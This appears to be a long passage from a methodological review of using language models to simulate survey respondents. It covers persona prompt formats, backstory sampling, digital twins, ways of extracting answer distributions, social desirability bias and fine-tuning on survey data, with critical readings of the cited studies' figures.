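A stronger model cannot extract information that the traits do not contain. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression to the answers of about 960 real respondents to a Taiwanese survey conducted after the January 2024 elections. Given five background traits, it correctly predicted 47.0% of answers to 14 political questions, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. The regression gained almost nothing even though Ku and colleagues count party identification among the background traits. When a demographic backstory fails to predict an individual's answer, the main reason may be that people with the same background disagree. A silicon sample can still succeed then, but only by reproducing the distribution of answers within each group.

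### First person, second person or interview

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares ways to assign a role to a model and distinguishes three common formats. A direct prompt reads "You are a Hispanic woman," and a third-person prompt reads "Think of a Hispanic woman." An interview prompt gives the same facts as questions and answers, and the model continues the interview as the interviewee.

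Argyle and colleagues used an interview format for their twelve-question study and a first-person description for the votes. First-person text suits a base model, which continues it in the same voice, while text that begins "you are" suits an instruction-tuned model. The interview format has a practical advantage for questions with fixed options, because the earlier answers show the model how to respond. The prompt for the last question contained up to eleven examples of a short answer chosen from a list.

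The wording of a prompt can change the answers even when the facts about the respondent stay the same, and wording that helps one model may not help another. Survey researchers have long known that people give fewer socially approved answers when a question asks about someone else. Chapala and colleagues therefore rewrote their prompts to describe "the respondent" and ask what that person would think. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average divergence from human answers by 0.039, from a starting value of 0.172, and also reduced the gap between simulated and human support for socially approved answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, it narrowed that gap, but the change in divergence was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed no reliable benefit.

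Copying survey labels into a prompt can also mislead a model. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated respondents from the European Social Survey by listing each person's recorded answers in the prompt. One answer recorded whether children had ever lived in the household. This question was only for people with no children currently at home, so "Not applicable" means the person lives with children. The label appeared without explanation in 34.5% of the prompts, and a model could easily take it to mean the opposite. The prompts also called each person a "consumer", a term from market research, before asking about trust, religion and immigration.

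### Copying people or drawing traits at random

Copying backstories from real respondents, as Argyle and colleagues did, requires individual records, which a researcher usually doesn't have before running a survey. In *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), Sun, Lee and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the population share of each trait. A program picks a race at random according to the racial shares, then an age according to the age shares, and so on through eight traits. The resulting backstory may not match any real person. Sun and colleagues generated 5,441 backstories, one for each respondent in their ANES 2020 data, and had GPT-3.5 choose between Biden and Trump for each.

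Biden received an average of 57.43% of the vote across ten such random samples, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. His share among the real respondents was 58.88%. He received 55.61% in a sample with copied backstories, so the random samples were closer to the real share.

The small standard deviation shows only that the result is repeatable. If each of 5,441 simulated respondents independently had a 57% chance of choosing Biden, his share would vary by about √(0.57 × 0.43 / 5441), or 0.7 points, between samples. All ten samples put Biden below his real share, which suggests a consistent error of about a point and a half. Sun and colleagues recommend starting with about 200 simulated respondents, but by the same formula, a sample that size would vary by 3.5 points, which is too much for a close election.

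The better overall result from random backstories does not show that they are better than copied ones. In one analysis by party, 99.96% of simulated Democrats chose Biden and 99.22% of simulated Republicans chose Trump, more extreme than the real votes. Sun and colleagues also tried the method on ten questions about political and social issues. The simulated shares were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones only for income inequality.

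The main drawback of drawing traits separately is that it loses the correlations between them. Suppose half of an electorate is Democratic and half Republican, and half is liberal and half conservative. Most Democrats are liberal and most Republicans are conservative, but a program that draws the two traits separately makes all four combinations equally common.

| Combination | Real share | Share with separate draws | Republican vote |
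|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| Conservative Democrat | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| Liberal Republican | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Conservative Republican | 45% | 25% | 100% |

Suppose the model predicts the vote of each combination perfectly. Republicans then get 50% of the vote with either set of shares, so the topline doesn't reveal a problem. But the Republican vote rises from 6% to 30% among liberals and falls from 94% to 70% among conservatives, which shrinks the gap between them from 88 points to 40.

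The topline is still correct here only because the example is symmetrical. If conservative Democrats voted 60% Republican and liberal Republicans 80%, the true total would be 52%, but separate draws would give 60%. Such an error can also offset an error by the model by chance, which may be why the random samples came closer to Biden's real share than the copied sample did.

Researchers can avoid the problem by copying whole records or by drawing from a table that shows how often each combination occurs. Chapala and colleagues acknowledge that separate draws can produce rare or implausible people. They chose separate draws partly to cover a wide range of profiles and partly because Sun and colleagues had obtained better toplines that way. Covering a wide range makes sense for studying how a model reacts to traits, but neither reason justifies using the method to estimate differences between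 groups.

### Interviews and digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's answers to many questions, or from a long interview with that person. The best-known example is a 2024 project first titled "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People". Its current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society, choosing follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts average 6,491 words. Participants also filled in the core of the General Social Survey and a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later, which showed how consistently each person responded.

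Park and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate each participant using different kinds of information. For the survey-based twins, they left out the answers they wanted to predict and dropped test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or other survey items. The table shows how often the simulated answer exactly matched the participant's answer on the 150 core questions of the General Social Survey.

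| Source of the answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model with demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic backstories were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. A paragraph that participants wrote about themselves was no better, so text doesn't help just because it is personal. The interview and the survey answers each added about nine points. Combining them added more, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. The combined twins were also about as accurate as decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the same questions (72.6%),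 although the twins had no such training.

The original version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%, which was the twins' rate of exact matches divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. This adjustment is fair, since a model can't be expected to match people's answers more often than they do themselves, but it makes weak results look stronger. In the current study, always giving the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and dividing that by the participants' consistency of 79.5% raises it to 75%.

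The interview data were not public, so other researchers could not use them to build their own twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) provides a public dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans, who answered 500 questions in four rounds, taking 2.42 hours on average. Of these questions, 279 measure personality, and the rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biases in judgment, and willingness to pay for products.

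Twins built from these answers reached 72% accuracy on held-back questions. To test the twins on new material, Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). The studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and news sharing. For each outcome, the researchers compared participants' answers with their twins' answers, which mostly came from GPT-4.1.

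| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 background traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 14 background traits include party and ideology. Adding the other 486 answers raised the correlation but did not significantly improve accuracy. The twins' mean answer also differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues compare this error to that of estimating the mean from only about ten people.

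### How accuracy can be high and correlation low

An accuracy above 70% and a correlation of 0.2 seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things. For both the held-back questions and the new studies, accuracy is

1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Near misses score high on this measure, and even random answers scored 62.9% in the new studies. The 72% from Twin-2K-500 is therefore not comparable with the 72.8% from Park and colleagues, who counted only exact matches.

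The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers. Suppose 100 people rate a policy from 1 to 5, and 30 choose 3, 40 choose 4 and 30 choose 5. If every twin answers 4, the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's is 0.6 out of a possible 4, so the accuracy is 85%. But the twins' answers don't show who likes the policy more. A language model can get high accuracy by predicting what people generally say, which it can often work out without knowing anything about the individual.

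The original interview study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them differently. It compared each participant's answers with the twin's across many questions, and a model can do well on that measure by predicting which questions tend to get high answers from everyone. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people, one question at a time, which is what a social scientist needs to learn who holds which view.

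A correlation of 0.2 is low, but the 500 answers may not allow a much higher one. In an earlier version of their paper, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same answers to predict each new outcome. It matched the twins only when trained on about 180 participants' real answers to that outcome, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the profiles, since personality scores and spending choices are of limited use in predicting someone's view of hiring algorithms.

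### When more detail helps

Detailed profiles helped far more in the interview study than in the 19 new studies. The interview study used a much newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but the content of the profiles probably matters too. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes to politics, religion and family from interviews and survey answers on similar subjects. When they used the same model and profiles to predict choices in the economic games, the added detail did not improve the predictions. The average error was 0.29 with the full profile and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

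In their Taiwanese study, Ku and colleagues look more closely at whether models can use related answers, with a design they call cross-survey transfer. A model receives a person's answers to 28 questions, along with the five background traits, and predicts that person's answers to 14 others, each related to at least one of the 28. Ku and colleagues also told the models how the population as a whole had answered, so a model could have scored 46.6% just by choosing the most common answer to each question.

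The best of three models, Qwen3.5 27B, predicted 52.1% of the answers correctly. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 58.3% using the same 28 answers and traits after training on real respondents. The extra answers clearly contained useful information, but the language model's improvement over guessing the most common answer was a little under half of the forest's.

The models did best on questions tied closely to party. They correctly predicted which party a person thought would best improve welfare 67.2% of the time on average, slightly more often than the forest. They did worst at predicting where people placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. They were right 23.3% of the time and the forest 56.1%, although the prompt included the person's national identity and views on the pace of independence and unification.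 Ku and colleagues suggest that the scale is hard to predict and that safety training may have made the models evasive, but the forest predicted the answers fairly well from the same information. The models may have been poor at converting such views into a number the way Taiwanese respondents do, which the forest could learn from examples.

### When more detail misleads

Extra detail can also make simulated people too predictable. Suchecki and Florès described 14,000 Europeans by 31 attributes, including 21 answers about personal values, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The attributes explained 19.2% of the variation in the human answers, 3.2 times as much in Gemini's answers, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The models tended to give people with the same profile the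 answer that seemed typical of it, even though real people with the same profile often disagree.

The typical answer is often a poor guide to an individual's answer. If a regression explains 19.2% of the variation in people's answers, its predictions correlate with those answers at about √0.192, or 0.44. The simulated answers correlated with the matched person's at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The models therefore predicted individuals less well than a simple regression on the same attributes, even though they relied on the profile much more heavily than the human data justify.

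The models relied most on the attributes closest in meaning to the question. For a question about climate change, how much the person cares about nature is an obvious clue. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. The values always came last in the prompt, right before the question, which may have increased their influence. Suchecki and Florès did not test other orders.

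Removing the most influential attributes from the prompts did not make the simulated respondents more like real ones. When Suchecki and Florès removed the top three for each question from GPT-5-mini's prompts, about half of the variation that the profile had explained disappeared, and the model relied on a few of the remaining attributes instead. Asking the model the same question again did not restore the missing individual differences either. The variation between its repeated answers was only 12% of the variation among people that the attributes left unexplained.

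Suchecki and Florès warn that adding detail may make answers more predictable without making them more like the individual's, but they did not compare short and long profiles. Park and colleagues did, and found that giving the model both interviews and survey answers roughly halved most of the distortions they measured in simulated samples, including exaggerated links between attitudes. This is good evidence that rich detail from a person's own answers can help, even if it leaves the simulated sample more regular than the real one.

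Adding invented details is riskier. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite a study in which a language model wrote the respondents' backstories, and the simulated populations moved further from real outcomes as the model added more attributes. These attributes contain no new information about any real person, but they still influence the simulated survey answers.

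## Turning model output into a distribution of answers

How a researcher extracts a model's answers can matter as much as the backstory, as GPT-3's two conflicting estimates of the 2016 vote showed. The three main methods are to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, to have the model give one answer at a time and count the results, and to ask the model to state a percentage for each option. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for putting questionnaires to language models, supports all three. It also lets the model answer freely and sorts the text into the survey's options afterwards.

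For one-token answers at a temperature of 1, reading the token probabilities and sampling the answer repeatedly estimate nearly the same distribution. Reading the probabilities takes one call instead of hundreds and adds no sampling noise. Both methods fail if the model puts almost all of its probability on one option.

### Reading token probabilities

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual steps. The prompt contains the question, the options labeled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researcher then reads the probability the model assigns to each letter and rescales these probabilities to sum to one, as Argyle and colleagues did with the candidates' names.

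Reading token probabilities requires access that many commercial models don't offer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see the probability of every token, but OpenAI's interface showed only the five most probable when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it, and later the top 20. Researchers can't see the probability of an option outside that list, so they have to guess a small value for it. The model may also start with words such as "My answer is" and give the letter a few tokens later. The letters' probabilities at the first position may then be a poor predictor of its eventual choice.

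Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested how much these details matter. They produced 32 million simulated answers with ten open-weight models and eight extraction methods, covering votes in the United States and Germany and seven attitude questions from Pew. They also reversed the order of the options and switched between lettered and unlettered lists, then measured how often a simulated respondent's answer stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 when the researchers read the first token and 0.74 when the software forced the models to write one of the valid options in a fixed format. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering did not consistently improve the match with human answers.

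### OpinionQA

Reading token probabilities became the standard way to compare models with opinion polls after *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and 60 demographic groups. The paper's dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, along with the answers of the public and of each group.

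Their measure takes into account that most survey answers have an order:

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose there are four options from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "A great deal". A model that always chooses the second option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always chooses "Not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both models the same score.

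When the prompt included no demographic information, every model's answers were further from the general public's than any of the 60 groups' answers were. For most models, the distance was about as large as that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

Santurkar and colleagues then named one of 22 groups in the prompt and asked 500 questions on which groups often disagree. They identified the group through an earlier survey answer, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. All but one of the models moved modestly closer to the named group. The match improved about equally for most groups, so groups that a model had represented badly still matched less well than others. The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts worked best for each question, which is impossible without human answers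 to compare against.

Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made some models less representative. Answers from OpenAI's base model davinci had a similarity of 0.792 to those of political moderates, compared with 0.705 for text-davinci-003, which was trained on such feedback. The tuned model typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. Its answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates, including more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, but missed the disagreement within those groups. Both models are now out of date, but researchers have since found the same concentration on a single answer in much newer ones.

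### Answer order and labels

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues questioned whether such similarity scores measure opinions at all. They put 25 questions from the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, from small ones with 110 million parameters up to GPT-4. The questions covered facts such as sex, education and health insurance, and the prompts contained no backstories.

All the models had a bias related to the letter A, and small ones chose it especially often, whatever answer it stood for. When the researchers replaced the label B with I, the small models favored I, which suggests that they were choosing letters that often begin English sentences.

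The researchers removed this bias by presenting the options in many orders and averaging the results. The base models' answers were then almost evenly spread on every question, including whether a person had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most people answer no. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

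This offers a simpler explanation for some of the OpinionQA results. If a model's answers are almost evenly spread, it will seem to represent whichever groups are most evenly divided. In the Pew data, the age and marital groups furthest from an even spread are people over 65 and widowed people, and Santurkar and colleagues found both groups poorly represented.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had the models fill in whole census questionnaires, showing each model its own earlier answers. They trained a classifier to tell these questionnaires from real ones. Its accuracy was above 90% for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 2016 ANES questions that Argyle and colleagues used, accuracy was at least 99%, although this test left out OpenAI's models.

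The classifier test is demanding, because a wrong share on one question or an odd combination of answers can reveal that the answers came from a model. It also differs from silicon sampling, where each backstory comes from a real person. The result is strong evidence against letting a model invent a population, but it doesn't show how well the model would answer one new question for a real respondent.

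Shuffling the answer options is still a sensible precaution in silicon sampling. It prevents a model's preference for a letter or position from looking like an opinion, though it can't add an opinion that the answers don't contain.

### Drawing one answer at a time

The most common method is to record one chosen option per simulated respondent, much as in a real survey. This works with any chat model because it requires only the text of the answer. Some simulations also need these individual records.

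The main problem is that the model keeps giving the most likely answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another favor a policy, and nothing else in the backstories separates supporters from opponents. A model that always gives each simulated respondent's most likely answer will report 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure will still be correct, at 50%. Even if the model gives each group's majority answer only 80% of the time, it will report 80% and 20% support, a 60-point gap. The distortion is smaller when the backstories do separate supporters from opponents, as they do for the votes of strong partisans.

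Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of respondent-question pairs. They also tested it on simpler tasks, in which they told it which distribution to produce and called it 200 times. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in every call. When told to answer 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1. On all six targets that required some variation, a single answer made up more than 94% of calls.

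The same happened when they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. This also explains why giving the model a sampling procedure did not help. Jang and colleagues told it to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if the number was below 0.7. Its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

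Newer models do better, but not reliably. Jang and colleagues measured the error with the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for two distributions to match. On five simple targets, the average distance was 0.52 for GPT-4o and about 0.29 for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, gave one answer at least 95% of the time on most targets, including the 70/30 split. Stronger models have come out since, so it is worth repeating the same call a few dozen times before treating a newer model's answers as random draws.

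The problem seems to come largely from instruction tuning. The developers of the open model OLMo 2 released a version from each stage of its training, and the average distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44 in the later versions. More training on ordinary text or code did not have this effect in another model family. Researchers have tried to correct the problem by training models on survey answers.

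Jang and colleagues also used the models' sensitivity to wording by randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the backstory from call to call. On 100 Pew questions, this reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the human answers from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any added variety would help a model that kept giving the same answer, but the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans also rose, from 0.57 to 0.68. However, an individual's simulated answer then depends partly on how the question happened to be worded and arranged.

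### Asking for percentages

A researcher can ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option instead of drawing answers. The model returns a short list of numbers, and the researcher checks that they add up to 100. Any chat model can do this. On the same 100 Pew questions, asking GPT-4o once per question, without backstories, reduced its average distance to 0.22. Matching the simulated respondents to the people who had answered each question did not make the single answers more accurate, so a mismatch between the two samples does not explain the difference.

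Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already compared several methods for simulating the answers of named groups, such as Democrats or women. The questions covered American opinions, values in different countries, and interest in books. The methods included reading token probabilities, asking the model to state percentages, and having it write 30 answers as one string of letters. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

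| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.455 | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| 30 answers in a row | 0.318 | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.291 | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

For all three models, the token probabilities were less accurate than a guess that every option is equally popular. A researcher who used only token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 was the worst of the three, although its stated percentages were the most accurate.

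The strings of 30 answers did much better, and their remaining disadvantage is partly due to the small sample. Even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. Jang and colleagues found that such lists are not really random draws. When they requested the same list ten times, the answers came in nearly the same order each time. The model seems to produce a sequence with roughly the right proportions, which it can't do when it gives only one answer per call.

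The percentages a model states are still guesses about other people. Meister and colleagues compared them with human guesses on the American opinion and book questions. Crowd workers' estimates of how a group had answered were off by 0.250, and GPT-4's by 0.204. As they point out, nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about others. The models' guesses can also be stereotyped. When the prompts only named the group, the models' answers implied that 25% of Democrats would be very likely to read a given book, compared with 12% of real Democrats. This error was much smaller when the prompts also included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

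#### Whose percentages?

Researchers can ask a model for percentages for a whole population, a group or a single backstory. Jang and colleagues asked about the population and Meister and colleagues mostly about groups, so neither approach simulates individual respondents. Ahnert and colleagues kept the silicon sample, asking for the probability of each answer given one respondent's backstory and then averaging the probabilities over everyone in a group. Of their eight methods, this one consistently matched the answers of human groups best. It avoids the collapse in the 60/40 example because each simulated respondent can count as 0.6 of a supporter instead of a whole one.

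Asking models for probabilities instead of choices makes a clear difference on questions that allow several answers. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had models answer three such questions from American and German surveys for up to 500 simulated respondents. Simulated respondents never chose 66 of the 128 options, counting each option once per model. With two of five models, no simulated respondent had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of the real respondents had. When the models instead stated how likely each respondent was to choose each option, none of the 128 averages was zero. Averaging probabilities almost guarantees this, but the average error also fell by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points on the two questions that didn't limit the number of choices.

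The German question allowed at most two choices, but the stated probabilities from two of the three models were far too high. They added up to 620% and 760% per respondent, compared with 192% for real respondents' choices. These models had apparently assigned each option a probability separately, without accounting for the limit. After Doudkin scaled the probabilities down to fit the limit, they were again more accurate than the single answers.

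Doudkin also asked the models for the population's percentages without simulating respondents. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the simulated respondents' chosen answers. Accurate population percentages therefore don't prove that simulating individuals contributed anything.

Stated percentages also leave out which answers go together. If a model gives a respondent a 60% chance of supporting a carbon tax and a 60% chance of supporting a ban on gas boilers, the percentages don't show whether the same people support both. Drawing the two answers separately would treat them as unrelated among people with that backstory, so a researcher studying relationships between attitudes needs more than a percentage for each question.

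#### An election forecast from stated vote shares

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, combined stated percentages with token probabilities. They asked a model what percentage of the vote a candidate would win in a given state and told it to answer with one whole number. They then read the probability the model assigned to each number from 0 to 100, which gave a distribution of possible vote shares. They used the two candidates' distributions to calculate each one's chance of winning the state, and used those chances to predict the Electoral College result.

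For 2020, the predicted vote shares were off by less than half a percentage point on average. The 2024 forecast, dated the day before the election, gave Kamala Harris a 95% chance of winning and 303 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 235, but Trump won by 312 to 226.

The 2020 result was probably mostly recall, since the model's training text included the outcome. The 2024 forecast may have relied on recall too, because the states Joe Biden won in 2020 were worth exactly 303 electoral votes in 2024. Bradshaw and colleagues also calculated the 95% by multiplying the states' chances together as if each result were independent. This makes a forecast look much more certain than it is, because a polling or forecasting error in Pennsylvania usually comes with a similar one in Michigan and Wisconsin.

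### "Don't know" and refusals

Some survey respondents say they don't know or decline to answer, and most comparisons between models and people leave them out. Santurkar and colleagues removed refusals before comparing opinions and analyzed the refusals separately. The models rarely refused the multiple-choice questions, with rates as low as 1–2% even for models trained not to take sides. Chapala and colleagues dropped "don't know" and similar answers from their ten ANES questions, which removed 0.3% to 13.7% of the human respondents, depending on the question.

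Leaving out people who answer "don't know" can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 45% of people favor a policy, 35% oppose it and 20% don't know. If the undecided are excluded, support is 45/80, or about 56%. A model that predicts 56% in favor and 44% against would match this result, even though it assigns an opinion to the 20% of people who have none. The omission matters most for unfamiliar topics, where a researcher may want to know how many people have a view at all.

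Blank answers from a model raise a similar problem. In one of Doudkin's tests, GPT-4o-mini returned an empty list for 131 of 324 simulated respondents when asked about their political activity on social media. Stated probabilities beat chosen answers by 4.7 points if an empty list counts as leaving every option unchecked, including "None of the above", but by only 1.6 points if it counts as choosing "None of the above". Researchers should therefore report how many answers were missing and how they counted them.

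### Socially approved answers

A distribution can also be wrong because the model favors answers that sound acceptable. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 had an extreme tendency to give "harmless" answers on politically sensitive subjects. Survey respondents do this too, and researchers call it social desirability bias.

In 2025, Chapala and colleagues tested several ways to reduce social desirability bias in language models, including third-person wording. For each of nine questions from the 2020 ANES, they decided which answer was more socially approved, such as more government help with health insurance. They measured how much further the simulated answers leaned toward it than the human answers did, on a scale from −1 to 1. All three models leaned toward the approved answers, by 0.12 to 0.22 on average. The approved answer was also more left-leaning on all nine questions, so the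 measure can't fully separate social desirability bias from a political slant.

They compared four changes to the prompts: rewording the questions neutrally and in the third person, reversing the questions' meaning, telling the model to reason logically, and assuring it that nobody would judge its answers. The table shows how each change affected the average size of the gap between simulated and human answers. A negative number means the gap shrank, and an asterisk marks changes larger than the statistical uncertainty across questions.

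| Change to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before any change | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Neutral, third-person wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Told to reason logically | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Assured of no judgment | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Only the neutral wording showed much promise, and it did not help the larger Llama model. Assuring GPT-4.1-mini that nobody would judge its answers made the gap larger, possibly because the assurance drew attention to being judged. Reversing a question sometimes changed its meaning. The original question about gender roles described a man who works while a woman looks after the home, and the reversed version described a couple who share both tasks. Someone could easily approve of both arrangements.

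The effect of the neutral wording varied by subject. With GPT-4.1-mini, it brought answers on climate change, racial diversity, drug addiction and gay marriage closer to the human ones in both the 2020 and the 2024 ANES. It made the overall match worse on income inequality, gun regulation and health insurance in both years. In a test of ten questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, it clearly reduced the bias in all three countries for only two of the questions. A researcher would need human answers to similar questions to know whether the new wording helps.

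## Training models on survey answers

Researchers who have human answers to similar questions can train the model on them, which is called fine-tuning. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that it makes better use of the information in the prompt. Most researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

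### The training target

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on country results from the World Values Survey. One example from their data is a question about how interested someone from Andorra would say they are in politics, with four options labeled A to D. The target is the share of Andorran respondents who chose each option: 15.16% very interested, 29.02% somewhat, 28.31% not very and 27.51% not at all. The software compares the model's rescaled probabilities for the four letters with these shares.

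The comparison uses a loss called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

L = Σ_a p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the group's recorded share for answer a, and q(a) is the model's probability for it. Training changes the parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs of questions and groups. The loss is zero only when q(a) equals p(a) for every answer.

Suppose 60% of a group favors a policy and 40% opposes it, but the model assigns 90% probability to "favor". The loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. If the model assigns 99% to "favor", the loss rises to 1.18, because the model now gives almost no probability to an answer that 40% of the group chose. If it assigned 50% to each answer, the loss would be only 0.02.

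Training on the most common answer alone would set the target at 100% "favor", with a loss of −ln q(favor). The correct prediction of 60% would then have a loss of 0.51 and the wrong prediction of 90% a loss of only 0.11, so training would push the model to exaggerate the majority. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained Llama-2-7B on both targets. The average Wasserstein distance from human answers was 0.173 with prompting alone, 0.163 after training on the most common answer, and 0.106 after training on the full shares. Training on copies of each question, with single answers in the human proportions, worked nearly as well (0.107 with 100 copies), so including the minority answers matters more than the format of the target.

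Training on human answers can also reverse the collapse of instruction-tuned models onto one answer. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. Two answers match 52% of the time in the 60/40 group (0.6² + 0.4²) and 82% of the time with a 90/10 model. They proved that the gap between the human and model rates cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence, so a loss near zero guarantees a realistic spread.

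They then trained four small models on individual answers from the General Social Survey, the ANES and the World Values Survey. Before training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human rate. Training on fewer examples could make a model less accurate. The fourth model started close to the human rate but rose to 2.2 times that rate on the General Social Survey before recovering. The measure covers only how concentrated the answers are, so a model that reversed a 60/40 split would get a perfect score.

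### Three studies and what they held back

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, used the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 General Social Survey questions from 1972 to 2021, reducing each answer to positive or negative. Alpaca-7B, a language model whose parameters stay fixed, processes the text of each question, and a small trained layer condenses the result into 50 numbers. The model also learns 50 numbers for each survey year and 50 for each respondent. It learns the respondent's numbers from that person's other answers, including party and ideology, instead of reading a backstory. A small network then combines the three sets into the probability of a positive answer.

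Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset whose training part contains 3,229 questions from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, with the distribution of answers in 22 groups such as Southerners, Hispanic people and atheists. A single trait defines each group, so the results don't show how well training works with a ten-trait backstory. Cao and colleagues trained on 46 countries and 150 questions, and held out other countries and a block of questions about politics for testing.

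A trained model may have to generalize to new people, new questions, new groups or countries, or later years. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

| Study | New people | New questions | New groups or countries | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Suh and colleagues | Not separately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Not separately | Yes | Yes | No |

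### New people

Kim and Lee hid a tenth of all answers at a time and used their model to predict them. The training data still contained other answers from the same respondents, so this did not fully test the model on new people. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive answer above a random negative one, was 0.868 (guessing gives 0.5).

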